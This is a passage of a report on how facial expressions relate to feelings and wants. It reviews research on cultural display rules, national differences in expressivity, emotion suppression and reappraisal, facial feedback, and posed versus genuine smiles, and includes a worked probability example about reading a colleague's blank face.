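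In 1997, Ekman and his colleague Dacher Keltner dismissed the implicit-audience smiling experiments because they did not separate Duchenne smiles from other smiles. Duchenne smiles also raise the cheeks, and Ekman took them as a sign of real enjoyment. Fridlund answered that all the smiles in these experiments came from people who were alone. Ekman had used solitary expressions as evidence against the social theory of displays, so he could not easily discount these smiles on the grounds that they might be merely social.

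In the same year Ekman revised his theory. He allowed that people may follow well-established display rules when alone, and suggested that they may imagine how others would react and that some rules may apply specifically to solitude. Crivelli and Fridlund think this change may be fatal to the idea of display rules and to much else in the theory. They also object that Ekman offered no way to tell when people who are alone are following display rules. Without one, nobody can be sure that such rules didn't affect the solitary faces in Friesen's experiment.

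They are right that the baseline is no longer secure, but the matching faces are still some evidence. If Japanese and American rules had differed as much in solitude as they are supposed to in company, the solitary faces should have differed too. Both groups of students may have followed the same rule, such as keeping one's composure in a laboratory. That could explain why a fifth of them showed nothing, though Ekman's explanation, that some people are not very expressive, fits just as well.

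### Repeating the design with American women

In *Idiocentric and allocentric differences in emotional expression, experience, and the coherence between* (2001), Matsumoto and Cenita Kupperbusch repeated the basic design with several improvements. They analysed 40 European American women, whom they divided by questionnaire into a more collectivist half and a more individualist half. Each woman watched a pleasant film sequence, with scenes such as a puppy playing with a flower, and an unpleasant one that included an amputation. She watched first alone and then either alone again or with the "professor in charge of the research" sitting opposite her, beside the television. Each combination of group and condition had ten women. The researchers attached dummy electrodes to keep the women from thinking about their faces, and asked them to rate their emotions after each sequence.

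A separate group of 183 students then judged silent 15-second clips of the women's faces on a scale from 1 to 9. For the amputation, the average ratings changed as follows between the first and second viewings:

| Women | Second viewing | Happiness displayed | Sadness displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More collectivist | With professor | 2.11 to 3.66 | 4.42 to 2.67 |
| More collectivist | Alone | 2.46 to 1.51 | 3.15 to 3.93 |
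| More individualist | With professor | 1.55 to 1.74 | 3.61 to 3.54 |
| More individualist | Alone | 2.05 to 1.31 | 3.62 to 3.54 |

The collectivist women looked much happier and less sad when the professor joined them, as the Japanese students had. But neither the professor's presence nor collectivism made a significant difference to the emotions the women reported. Among the ten collectivist women who watched the unpleasant sequence with the professor, those who reported less happiness tended to display more of it (a correlation of −0.81). Among those who watched it alone again, the correlation was +0.59. Matsumoto and Kupperbusch conclude that some people learn to separate their displays from their feelings when they are with others.

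This partly answers Fridlund. The researchers asked about emotion, included a control group, and had the professor sit and watch rather than conduct an interview. However, they rely on self-reports, which Ekman had refused to use. If a woman smiles to hide her disgust from a professor, she may also hide it on a form she fills in for his experiment.

The groups were also very small. In clips recorded before any of the women had met the professor, judges gave the individualist women who would later meet him an average happiness rating of 3.84 for the pleasant film, compared with 2.48 for those who would not. That chance gap of 1.36 is nearly as large as the main effect, a rise of 1.55. The significance tests on the ratings treat the judges, not the women, as the sample, so they are good evidence that other judges would see the same differences in these clips, but much weaker evidence that another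 forty women would behave the same way.

When the professor was present during the pleasant film, the collectivist women looked less happy and sadder than before, which is hard to explain as politeness or an effort to avoid conflict. Matsumoto and Kupperbusch acknowledge that this counts against the usual explanation of Friesen's result, that the Japanese smiled to preserve harmony with the experimenter. Matsumoto's earlier theory offers an explanation based on status. It predicts that people in hierarchical cultures show positive emotions to their superiors, but also that people in collectivist cultures show fewer positive emotions to strangers. Friesen's experimenter was both a superior and a stranger, and the study had no companion of lower status for comparison, so it is impossible to tell which mattered.

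### When the observer is the audience

Whatever caused the smiles, the experimenter in the white coat was the observer most likely to misread them. If he had learned from the solitary recordings how Japanese students react to surgery films, he would expect a grimace, and on seeing a student smile he would conclude that this student did not mind the film. Had he watched the student alone through a hidden camera, he would not have seen that smile, because his presence was part of the reason for it. *American Japanese Cultural Difference in Intensity Ratings of Facial* (1989) reports that the interviewer came from the student's own culture, so the smile was not a reaction to a foreigner.

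It would be equally wrong to conclude that a Japanese student who smiles in front of his professor is probably hiding disgust. As the host's dinners showed, how strongly a smile suggests one feeling rather than another depends on how much more often people smile when they have the first. An observer would need to know how often students smile at a superior when they are disgusted and how often when they are content. Friesen's experiment provides at best the first figure, because the only films the students watched with the interviewer present were stressful. If contented students smile at their professors just as often, the smile is no evidence of disgust at the film.

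## National differences in expressiveness and how observers correct for them

An observer who has just met someone doesn't know how often that person smiles when disgusted or when content. She may rely on what she believes about the person's country, such as that Finns show little emotion and Argentines a great deal. A population's expressivity is how strongly and how often its members, on average, show the emotions they feel. To measure it properly, researchers would have to record both feelings and faces in comparable situations across many countries. This is difficult, so they usually measure a proxy.

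Some researchers study norms by asking people which emotions they should show. Others film faces to see which emotions people display. A third group asks which emotions people would like to feel. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai calls these preferences "ideal affect" and distinguishes them from the emotions people actually feel. She and her colleagues found that European Americans valued excitement more than Hong Kong Chinese did, and calm less.

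Suppose a woman from Hong Kong smiles only faintly on holiday. She may be following a norm against grinning, or her face may move little whatever she feels. In either case she is happier than she looks. But she may instead be having the calm holiday she wanted, in which case her faint smile accurately shows a feeling she values highly.

### What people say they should show

Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 people in 32 countries for *Mapping expressive differences around the world* (2008). Their questionnaire asks what someone should do when they feel an emotion such as contempt for a colleague. The main options are to show it as it is, to manage it in one of Ekman and Friesen's four ways, or to soften it with a smile. Across countries, people endorsed more open expression towards their own group than towards outsiders. People in individualistic countries endorsed more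 expression overall than people in collectivist ones.

Rychlowska, Miyamoto and colleagues (2015), in *Heterogeneity of long-history migration explains cultural differences in reports of emotional expressivity*, examined whether such norms originate in migration. Their measure, historical heterogeneity, is the number of countries in which the ancestors of a country's present inhabitants lived in 1500. They argue that people whose faces were open and easy to read found it easier to cooperate where people from many places had to deal with one another without a shared language or customs, and that the habit persisted after those conditions ended. They reanalysed the survey from 32 countries and found that people in more heterogeneous countries endorsed more open expression, even after allowing for individualism and how often people move house. In a second study, of 726 people in nine countries,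 respondents from heterogeneous countries gave more weight to friendliness and lack of threat as reasons for smiling.

This theory groups countries differently from the usual contrast between East and West. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the heterogeneous countries include the United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Uruguay, and the homogeneous ones include Greece, Japan, Poland and Nigeria. But 32 countries is a small sample, and the countries differ in many other ways that might explain their norms.

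People may also fail to do what they say they should. Matsumoto, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Culture, Display Rules, and Emotion Judgments*, gave a similar questionnaire to 151 American and 78 Japanese students. The Japanese said that people should control their displays more, but nationality explained only 3 per cent of the variance in those answers. The two groups did not differ in what they said they actually do. The Americans also scored as more collectivist than the Japanese, contrary to the usual assumption. One possible reason is that people judge themselves against those around them, so a student in Tokyo who calls himself open may mean open by Tokyo standards. Self-reports can therefore show which norms people endorse, but they are weak evidence of how much people's faces move.

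### Filmed faces and daily smiles

Jeffrey Girard and Daniel McDuff used software to measure the smiles of more than 850,000 people in 31 countries as they watched advertisements. The British Academy's *When did humans start to smile?* reports that people smiled more if they came from individualistic or thinly populated countries, and that historical heterogeneity was the strongest predictor. Girard and McDuff avoided the problems of questionnaires by recording behaviour, but they did not know how viewers felt. People in some countries may have found the advertisements less funny, and the software may have measured smiles more accurately in some populations than in others.

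In *Heterogeneity of long-history migration predicts smiling, laughter and positive emotion* (2018), Niedenthal, Rychlowska and colleagues used a Gallup poll that asked nearly 149,000 adults in 142 countries, "Did you smile or laugh a lot yesterday?" The share who said yes ranged from 42 to 89 per cent and was higher in countries with more historical heterogeneity (a correlation of 0.32). But people in those countries also reported more enjoyment (a correlation of 0.38), so they may have smiled more because they felt more enjoyment, not because they were more expressive. Niedenthal and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether frequent smiling leads to positive emotion or follows from it.

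The Gallup figures also allow a rough estimate of how much people differ within countries. On average, 71.9 per cent of a country's respondents said yes, with a standard deviation between countries of 11.3 percentage points. If each country counts equally, about 6 per cent of the variance in individual answers lies between countries and 94 per cent within them. The 94 per cent overstates how much compatriots differ in lasting habits, because some of it reflects only who had a good or bad day. Even so, an observer who knows only a stranger's country knows very little about whether he smiled a lot yesterday. Historical heterogeneity accounts for about a tenth of the variance between countries.

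Differences between American states are smaller still. The states' averages correlate with their history of immigration at 0.46, but by the same calculation less than 0.2 per cent of the variance lies between states. Averages can correlate strongly with immigration history even when the people an observer is likely to meet hardly differ from state to state. Other divisions within a country can matter as much. *A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions* found that the share of videos with smiling was nearly nine percentage points higher for American women than for American men.

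A single expressivity score for a country also leaves out differences between emotions and over time. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a 2026 review of 21 studies, describes research on 84 athletes at the 2004 Olympics. Their faces were similar across cultures immediately after they won or lost. Within a few seconds, athletes from collectivist countries began to mask their emotions more, while those from individualistic countries became more expressive. An observer judging how much an athlete cared about a match should therefore look at the first reaction. But in a related study of pride and shame, athletes from individualistic countries showed less shame, so which group is more expressive depends on the emotion.

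How much emotion people show also depends on who they are with. According to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural display rules*, Americans in a 1990 study found negative emotions more acceptable in close relationships, whereas Japanese participants found them more appropriate towards outsiders or people of lower status. The 2018 study of students fits this pattern, since the Japanese reported more control than the Americans chiefly with close friends. Japanese reserve may therefore be greater among close friends than among strangers, contrary to what a visitor might expect.

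### Rating the face and the feeling

People who know that displays can overstate or understate feelings may correct for this. Matsumoto, Kasri and Kooken (1999) tested this in *American-Japanese Cultural Differences in Judgements of Expression Intensity and Subjective Experience*. They showed 128 American and 80 Japanese students 56 photographs of Japanese and white people posing seven emotions. Within each emotion, the posers had moved the same facial muscles. The students rated each face twice, once for the strength of the display and once for what the person was actually feeling.

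The Americans rated the display as more intense than the feeling behind it for every emotion and every type of poser. On average, 68 per cent of them rated the display higher and 18 per cent rated the feeling higher. The Japanese rated the two about equally. Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that Americans expect people to show more than they feel and discount displays accordingly. However, a second group of 50 Americans, who rated displays and feelings in separate rounds, discounted surprise and most negative emotions but did not discount smiles. This matters for inferring desires, because a smile is the main evidence that someone is pleased.

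The study also reports that the Japanese inferred stronger feelings than the Americans did, but this difference follows from how the researchers rescaled the ratings and is not separate evidence that Japanese observers see more feeling in a face. The Americans gave higher ratings in general, so the researchers rescaled each country's ratings around that country's own average for displays and feelings combined. After this step, if Americans rate displays above feelings and the Japanese rate them equally, the Americans must come out higher on displays and lower on feelings than the Japanese.

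A study from 2002 varied the strength of the expressions by digitally blending each photograph with a neutral picture of the same person. The Japanese rated the feeling above the display when the expression was weak, as if they assumed that the person was holding something back. The 2018 study used the same pictures. Among participants who identified the intended emotion, the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 8 were:

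| Expression | Americans, display | Americans, feeling | Japanese, display | Japanese, feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (50%) | 4.32 | 4.46 | 3.18 | 3.54 |
| Strong (100%) | 6.02 | 5.87 | 5.38 | 4.81 |
| Very strong (125%) | 6.49 | 6.24 | 6.13 | 5.28 |

Japanese participants again inferred more feeling than weak expressions showed, but this time they also discounted strong ones, and by more than the Americans did. In the earlier studies they had taken strong expressions at face value, seemingly reasoning that anyone who showed so much must have had good cause. Matsumoto and colleagues say they have no explanation for the change. Without rescaling, Japanese participants' average ratings of feeling are lower than the Americans' at every strength of expression. Across the studies, Japanese observers have consistently inferred more feeling than weak expressions show, but it is uncertain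 whether they take strong ones at face value.

The 2018 paper attributes 69 per cent of the difference between the two countries' rating patterns to display rules, because the effect shrank by that much when the researchers adjusted for participants' questionnaire answers. This is surprising, since those answers differed little between countries. The two analyses also seem to cover different people, which may account for some of the 69 per cent. The reported statistics imply about 163 participants before the adjustment and 211 after it. A follow-up with 86 American students suggests a simpler explanation, that people judge others by their own habits. The gap between the two ratings was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for how much the students showed or suppressed their own emotions.

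These studies cannot show whether the corrections were right, because the people in the photographs were posing and nobody recorded what they felt. But the Americans discounted Japanese and white faces alike, which is revealing because a correction that works in one's own country may be wrong in another. If a Japanese colleague rarely grins, an American who discounts her grin out of habit is adjusting in the wrong direction.

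### Recognising emotions in one's own group

Observers also have to identify an emotion before they can judge its strength. In a 2002 meta-analysis, Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady found that people recognise emotions more accurately in members of their own cultural group. One explanation is that populations have facial "accents", small differences in how they make the same expression. The 2026 review cites a study in which students from Quebec and Gabon posed emotions in response to scenarios. The two groups used somewhat different muscles, especially for emotions that arise between people, such as anger, contempt and shame. Their expressions of disgust and fear differed less.

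Matsumoto disputed the in-group advantage on methodological grounds. He argued that a fair test needs observers from each group to judge faces from both, and that the faces must show the same muscle movements at the same strength, because otherwise one group's pictures might be clearer. But this second requirement removes national differences in expression. If people recognise their compatriots' emotions better because they know how their compatriots smile, researchers who make every smile identical will find no advantage. That result would show only that the advantage doesn't come from favouring familiar-looking people.

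Both sides may be partly right. Wood, Rychlowska and Niedenthal, in *Heterogeneity of long-history migration predicts emotion recognition accuracy*, reanalysed cross-cultural studies from 92 articles and found that observers recognised emotions more accurately when the person making the face came from a country with a long history of diverse migration. The migration history of the observer's own country made no difference. So some populations do seem to make clearer faces, as Matsumoto feared. But observers from different countries can also interpret identical faces differently. In the 2018 study, 77 per cent of Americans and 58 per cent of Japanese chose "sadness" for the strong sad faces, while 97 per cent of each group chose "happiness" for the happy ones. Across cultures, a pleased face is probably easier to identify than a disappointed one.

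### A Finn in Buenos Aires

Suppose Aino grew up in Helsinki and has worked in Buenos Aires for fifteen years. Her manager, Martín, offers her a new project, and she doesn't smile. He wants to know whether she would like it, and at first he thinks it equally likely that she would or wouldn't.

Her case can use the same probabilities of a smile as the dinner guests. An expressive person smiles with probability 0.9 if she likes the offer and 0.1 if she doesn't. For a reserved person, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.05. Suppose also, for illustration, that 30 per cent of Argentines and 60 per cent of Finns are reserved.

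| Martín's assumption about Aino | Probability that she wants the project, after no smile |
|---|---|
| Certainly expressive | 0.10 |
| 30% likely to be reserved, like an Argentine | 0.23 |
| 60% likely to be reserved, like a Finn | 0.33 |
| Certainly reserved | 0.42 |

If she is like other Finns, taking her nationality into account modestly improves his estimate. A single informative memory would help him more. Suppose he recalls that she kept a straight face when the company granted a transfer she had certainly wanted. The probability that she is reserved then rises to 75 per cent if he started from the Argentine figure, or 91 per cent if he started from the Finnish one. The probability that she wants the project becomes 37 or 41 per cent, respectively. The choice of national average now changes his estimate by four percentage points instead of about ten.

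It is also unclear which average applies to Aino. The review reports a study of three-year-old girls in which Chinese girls adopted into American families showed more disgust than girls growing up in China, so upbringing can matter more than ancestry. It also describes Hmong American students whose facial expressions while reliving emotional events were almost the same as those of European Americans, except that fewer of them showed non-Duchenne smiles when recalling happiness. Aino arrived as an adult, and she may have picked up local habits for meetings while keeping Finnish ones for her family. People who choose to emigrate may also have been unusual in their home country.

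Aino may even have overcorrected. *Smiling across borders*, a 2026 paper on how members of a host culture respond to immigrants, combined four studies in which people saw an immigrant with either a smile or a neutral face. They judged the smiling immigrant to be much warmer (by 1.32 standard deviations) and somewhat more competent (by 0.44). An immigrant who notices this has good reason to smile at her colleagues whatever she feels. If Aino has learned to do so, Martín should treat her smiles like the polite guest's, which reveal little, because he will misread her if he relies on the Finnish average.

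### When a correction becomes a stereotype

Martín has reason to use a group average if he knows little about Aino and the groups really differ in how they show that emotion in that kind of company. He also has to let what he learns about her outweigh the average. He would be stereotyping if he concluded from "60 per cent of Finns are reserved" that Aino is reserved, or if he still relied on the Finnish average after months of watching her laugh in meetings.

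He could also err by changing the wrong part of the formula. Evidence about expressivity bears only on the display term, so it gives him no reason to alter the prior and decide that Finns want less responsibility than Argentines do. It also gives him no reason to read a blank face as hidden enthusiasm. Even if he were certain that Aino was reserved, her failure to smile would still count slightly against her wanting the project, though less than it would if she were expressive.

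A correction that is accurate on average can still be unfair to individuals. Suppose Martín also manages Elina, a Finn who smiles at everything she likes. She keeps a straight face at the same offer because she doesn't want it. If he allows for Finnish reserve, he is more likely to press it on her than on an equally expressive Argentine. He might make fewer mistakes about Finns overall, but the adjustment would put Elina at a disadvantage because she isn't reserved. He could avoid this by asking each of them in private, where they have less reason to be polite.

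## Suppressing an expression without changing the appraisal

Elina kept a straight face because the offer didn't appeal to her. A colleague might look just as calm while he fumed about the extra work, or he might have fumed at first and then decided the request was a compliment. Gross (1998), in *Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation*, distinguishes the colleague's two possible responses by when a person intervenes in an emotion.

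In his model, an emotion starts when someone evaluates a situation. The evaluation sets off tendencies to feel, behave and respond physically in certain ways, which the person can still modify. Suppose a woman's uncle enrages her with political speeches at family dinners. She can intervene before she gets angry by skipping the dinner, seating him at the far end of the table, concentrating on her food, or reminding herself that he is lonely and means no harm. The last is reappraisal, because it changes how she evaluates the speech. If she gets angry anyway and keeps her face still, she is using expressive suppression.

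Her uncle sees a calm face either way. If she has reappraised, he is right to think that she isn't angry. If she is suppressing her anger, her appraisal hasn't changed and he is wrong. In the formula for inverse appraisal, reappraisal affects the appraisal term, P(e | b,d,o), and suppression affects only the display term, P(x | e). Gross points out that someone who cannot see that he has given offence has no reason to apologise or stop, so the person who hides her anger will probably be given more reason to be angry.

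A calm face can accurately show what someone feels and still mislead an observer about what she wants. Gross and John (2003) give the example of an applicant who treats an admissions interview as a chance to find out how much she likes the school, instead of as a test of her worth. If this works, she will look calm because she is calm. But she still wants a place, so an interviewer who takes her for indifferent has misread her. If she had instead decided that she would be happier elsewhere, she would have changed the desire itself.

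### Straight faces at an amputation

In *Emotional Suppression*, Gross and Levenson (1993) showed a short disgusting film to 43 men and 42 women. They told some to just watch, and others to behave so that an onlooker would not know they were feeling anything. The second group showed less emotion but reported feeling just as much. They moved less and their hearts slowed, but they blinked more and showed signs of greater activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for exertion. Men and women responded alike.

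Gross's 1998 experiment added reappraisal. He showed 120 students a short abstract film, then one about the treatment of burns, then a 64-second close-up of an arm amputation. Before the amputation, he gave a third of them the suppression instruction. He told another third to take a detached attitude, think about the technical aspects of what they saw and try not to feel anything. The rest just watched. A camera behind darkened glass recorded them, and four coders who did not know the instructions rated the disgust they showed. The students rated their own disgust from 0 to 8.

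The numbers below are average changes from a resting baseline. Skin conductance rises as people sweat, and finger pulse amplitude falls as blood vessels narrow. Both changes indicate sympathetic activity.

| Instruction | Disgust displayed | Disgust reported | Skin conductance | Finger pulse amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just watch | +2.30 | (comparison group) | +0.34 | −3.25 |
| Reappraise | +0.82 | Less than watchers | +0.13 | −2.70 |
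| Suppress | +0.35 | No significant difference from watchers | +0.79 | −6.08 |

Someone who saw only the faces would have thought the suppressors were the least disgusted group, but they reported feeling about as much disgust as the students who just watched. With 40 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest reduction in the suppressors' disgust, but the 1993 study also found no reduction.

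Ekman suspected that Friesen's Japanese students would have hidden their emotions on a self-report form as well as on their faces. Gross's students hid their disgust from an imagined onlooker but then reported it, so people who hide an emotion on their faces do not always hide it on a form. However, Gross's students were following an instruction about how to behave during a film, and a display rule learned in childhood might well extend to the form.

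The evidence that reappraisal changes feelings is weaker. Gross told the reappraisers to feel nothing and then asked them what they felt, so some may have given the answer he seemed to want. Their physiological responses did not differ significantly from those of students who just watched. *How and Why Emotions are Expressed* (Nikolic, Kret and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment in which people either distanced themselves from unpleasant material or immersed themselves in it. The strategy affected their autonomic activity, so reappraisal can sometimes change the body's response as well.

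The two strategies also overlapped. Afterwards, Gross asked the students whether they had felt emotions and tried to hide them. The suppressors agreed more than the reappraisers did, but the difference only just reached statistical significance. Some of the reappraisers' calm was probably suppression too. The two strategies are likely to be harder to tell apart outside a laboratory, where nobody assigns people a strategy.

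Seven other students asked Gross to stop the amputation film, and he left them out of the analysis. Three had just been watching. The other four had been trying to suppress their facial reactions, but they revealed how they felt by asking him to stop.

Suppression seems to affect amusement differently from disgust. In Gross and Levenson's *Hiding feelings* (1997), 180 women watched sad, neutral and amusing films, and half of them hid their reactions. Those who did showed less emotion during all three films and reported less amusement during the sad and amusing ones. Stifling a laugh in a meeting may therefore make the joke a little less funny, but stifling a grimace probably doesn't reduce disgust. Suppression had no physiological effect during the neutral film, which suggests that the extra arousal during the other two comes from holding back a reaction, not just from keeping still.

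### Living with someone who suppresses

Gross and John developed a questionnaire to measure how habitually people suppress their emotions. They found that habitual suppressors feel and show less positive emotion than other people but feel more negative emotion. An observer who sees little joy in such a person and concludes that he feels little is therefore partly right, but is likely to underestimate his distress. These findings are correlations, so people who feel worse may simply have more to hide.

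Suppression also affects the other person in a conversation. In Butler and colleagues' *The social consequences of expressive suppression* (2003), pairs of women who did not know each other discussed an upsetting topic. In the first of two experiments, one woman in each pair suppressed her emotions, reappraised, or behaved naturally. Only suppression disrupted the conversation and magnified the other woman's blood pressure response. Later experiments found heightened stress in both partners when one of them suppressed, including in romantic couples. The partners may just have found it stressful to talk to someone who hardly reacted, so these results do not show that they detected the hidden emotion.

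Research on culture supports that explanation. Butler, Lee and Gross, in *Emotion regulation and culture* (2007), found that when Americans with Western European values suppressed their emotions, they became less responsive, and their partners saw them more negatively and were more hostile. These effects were weaker when the suppressors held more Asian values, apparently because they stayed more responsive while hiding what they felt. Suppressing an expression may therefore harm a conversation less if the listener shows attention in other ways.

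Hiding an emotion can also be useful. Bonanno (2004) mentions speakers who conceal their fear from an audience and people who play down their anger while mediating a conflict. The mediator hides her anger because she wants to end the quarrel more than she wants to vent.

### How closely faces follow feelings

The agreement between feeling and display, which psychologists call coherence, is weak even when people have not been told to hide anything. This suggests that suppression is not the main reason that faces mislead. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. On average, the complete predicted expression accompanied the emotion 13% of the time, or 23% when they also counted partial expressions. The average correlation between the strength of the reported emotion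 and the strength of the expression was 0.30. Coherence was highest for disgust and lowest for surprise.

Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that these emotions do not reliably produce their predicted faces. In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), Witkower, Rule and Tracy draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They calculate that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. They also object that the main analyses left out amusement and studies that followed the same person over time, both of which tend to show closer agreement between emotion and face.

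An observer needs to know how often she would be right, and comparing the correlation with other effects in psychology is little help with that. Suppose she picks two people at random and bets that the one who shows more disgust also feels more. If feelings and displays both follow a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation of 0.30 between them means she will win about 60 per cent of her bets, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Those odds make the bet worth taking, but they are too weak to rely on when deciding what a particular person wants.

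She can do better by comparing one person's reactions at different times, as the host did with the soup and the fish, because his expressivity then stays roughly constant. Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013), in *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression*, collected laboratory studies that measured how closely each participant's face followed his or her own changing feelings. The average correlations were:

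| Emotion | Within-person correlation |
|---|---|
| Amusement | 0.56 to 0.73 |
| Other positive emotions | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Surprise | 0.46 |
| Disgust | 0.04 to 0.35 |
| Sadness | 0.10 to 0.40, and 0.74 in one study |
| Anger | 0.19 |
| Fear | 0.06 to 0.11 |

Several of these ranges rest on one or two studies, and some of the figures for sadness and positive emotions come from ratings of how pleasant a picture was. The high figure for sadness comes from a film of a crying woman, whose expression viewers may have mimicked. For amusement, the correlation is 0.73, so the observer who guesses that someone was more amused when he smiled more would be right about 76 per cent of the time. She can therefore learn a good deal about which jokes a friend enjoys by watching his face, but much less about what frightens or angers him. In one study, schoolchildren lost a game and a prize to a cheat, and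 an average of only 4 per cent looked angry.

Defenders of basic emotion theory object that laboratory emotions are too weak to move the face. Reisenzein and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this is the main explanation. Some studies aroused fairly strong emotions, and even moderate amusement shows on the face. Electrodes that detect muscle activity too slight to see have not revealed closer agreement between emotion and expression. Researchers who tested directly for an effect of emotional strength found that agreement increased with it for amusement but not for surprise or sadness. The mismatch also appears outside the laboratory, where researchers who studied bullfighters confronting a bull did not find the expected expressions.

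Inhibition does not explain the gap between feelings and facial expressions any better. If people were hiding their emotions from each other, their faces should match their feelings when they are alone, but this is generally true only of amusement. Being with others has no effect on facial expressions of surprise and tends to make people smile more at jokes.

An observer trying to work out what a person wants may not need to tell anger from fear, since both suggest that the event was unwelcome. Reisenzein and colleagues note that the most common facial movement in sadness, anger and fear is a furrowed brow, which may reflect something these emotions share, such as displeasure or a frustrated goal. This makes a frown more useful for inverse appraisal than for naming an emotion. But people also frown from mental effort. In the picture studies, the correlation between displeasure and activity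 in the frowning muscle was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

These results also bear on what an emotion is. In *Coherence of emotional response systems*, Mauss, Zerwas and colleagues (2024) contrast theories in which one central mechanism drives feeling, behaviour and physiology with theories in which these responses arise separately and people group them together as "anger" or "fear". If the simplest version of the first view were right, the responses would agree more closely as an emotion grew stronger, and to much the same degree for every emotion. The studies of surprise and fear do not fit this pattern, but the close agreement for amusement is hard to explain on the second view. Mauss and colleagues propose a middle position, in which the responses agree to some extent, but how much depends on the emotion, the person and the situation.

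### Whether a smile makes people happier

So far, this report has described feelings that come first and may or may not show on the face. According to the facial feedback hypothesis, facial expressions also affect feelings. If this effect were strong, people who faked an emotion could come to feel it.

In *The role of facial response in the experience of emotion* (1979), Tourangeau and Ellsworth had participants watch a frightening, sad or neutral film. Some held their faces in a fearful position, a sad one, or an effortful grimace with no emotional meaning, while others were given no position to hold. The participants believed the study was about subliminal perception and that the positions prevented errors in the physiological recordings. The films strongly affected the emotions they reported, but their facial positions had no effect. A 1984 review nevertheless claimed that the effects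 of facial feedback were large and consistent. In *The Role of Facial Response in the Experience of Emotion*, Matsumoto (1987) disputed this, partly because he doubted that the faces in these experiments were valid stand-ins for emotional expressions. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Facial Feedback Literature*, Coles (2017) combined 286 estimates and found that the effects were small and variable.

Coles then organised a test that supporters and critics of the hypothesis designed together. The Many Smiles Collaboration published the results from 3,878 participants in 19 countries in 2022. Participants reported more happiness after they copied a smile from a photograph or moved the corresponding muscles on instruction. A third method, in which they held a pen between their teeth to form a smile without thinking of it as one, gave inconclusive results. The first two methods make it fairly obvious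 to participants that they are smiling, so their beliefs about what a smile should do may account for some of the effect.

If a guest's polite smile cheers him slightly, it becomes a slightly more accurate sign of his mood. It still isn't evidence of what he thinks of the dish, because smiling at anything else would have cheered him just as much. *Hiding feelings* is consistent with a modest effect of expression on amusement, since women who held back their smiles reported feeling less amused. But the disgust experiments provide no evidence that keeping a still face makes an amputation less disgusting.

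### Smiles that employers pay for

Many workers have to change their displays as part of the job. *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's study of flight attendants, distinguishes surface acting, in which a worker displays an emotion she doesn't feel, from deep acting, in which she tries to feel it. The organisational psychologist Alicia Grandey later used Gross's model to classify deep acting as intervening before the emotion develops and surface acting as intervening afterwards. Surface acting demands more than the suppression in Gross's experiments, though, because an attendant has to smile as well as hide her irritation.

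If an airline requires its attendants to smile at everyone, they will smile at passengers they dislike almost as often as at those they like. A passenger can then learn as little from their smiles as the host could from the polite guest's. Mauss, Shallcross and colleagues (2011), in *Don't Hide Your Happiness!*, argue that showing positive emotion brings people closer when it accurately reflects what someone feels, and that an unfelt smile may push them apart.

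Deep acting is a harder case for an observer. Hochschild describes trainers who encouraged attendants to think of the cabin as their own living room and the passengers as their guests. An attendant who manages this may feel real warmth towards a rude passenger, and her smile then accurately shows what she feels. The passenger would still be wrong to conclude that she wants his company, since she worked up the warmth to do her job. She may want to keep her wages, or she may believe that frightened travellers deserve kindness and be glad of a method that helps her provide it. Her smile looks the same in both cases, so how she treats a rude stranger on her day off would be better evidence of her motive.

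### Looking past the face

When people keep an emotion off their faces, it may still show in their bodies. In Gross's experiment, skin conductance and finger pulse differed between the suppressors and the students who just watched. But the suppressors reported no more disgust than those students, so anyone who used sweating to measure disgust would have overestimated theirs. The same observer would have missed that the reappraisers reported less disgust, because their bodies responded much as the watchers' did.

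Some of the arousal began before anything disgusting appeared on the screen. While the students were still listening to their instructions, skin conductance fell by 0.20 among those who would just watch but rose by 0.36 among those who would have to suppress their expressions. Gross thinks the second group was worried about the task and bracing for it.

Arousal is also a poor guide to whether someone likes or dislikes an event. In *Hiding feelings*, women who suppressed their reactions showed increased sympathetic activation during both sad and amusing films. Similarly, a bidder at an auction who keeps a blank face while her heart races may badly want the painting, may fear she has bid too much and hope that someone outbids her, or may be working hard to look indifferent. An observer who already knew that she either wanted the painting or didn't care could learn something from her pulse,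 but he could not use it to tell hope from dread. He would also need to know her usual heart rate, because pulses vary between people for reasons unrelated to what they want.

A listener can learn more from someone's voice than from their pulse, since a warm tone and a bitter one suggest opposite attitudes. But people can control their voices as well as their faces, and the film experiments didn't test whether they succeed, because the participants had no need to speak. Some people also speak flatly whatever they feel. Nikolic and colleagues cite studies of patients with injuries involving the right frontal operculum, a region towards the front of the brain, who no longer spontaneously put emotion into their speech but still understand it in other people's. A listener who takes such a patient's flat "thank you" for indifference makes the same mistake as the host with her reserved guest.

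## Posed and genuine smiles

Research on how people smile only weakly supports the common belief that the eyes show whether a smile is real. The belief is based on the Duchenne smile, in which the skin beside the eyes crinkles. Anatomists still describe this smile as a typical sign of genuine positive emotion, for instance in *An Interdisciplinary Review of the Zygomaticus Muscles* (2025). If the eyes did show whether a smile was real, the host could tell from her polite guest's smile whether he enjoyed the dish, with little need to consider his pulse or tone of voice. Part of the problem is that "genuine" has several meanings.

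### Four contrasts

A smile is posed if the person makes it deliberately and spontaneous if she smiles without deciding to. It is felt if she is enjoying something at the time. It is polite if a social expectation prompts it and amused if something funny does. It is deceptive only if she wants someone to believe she is enjoying something when she isn't.

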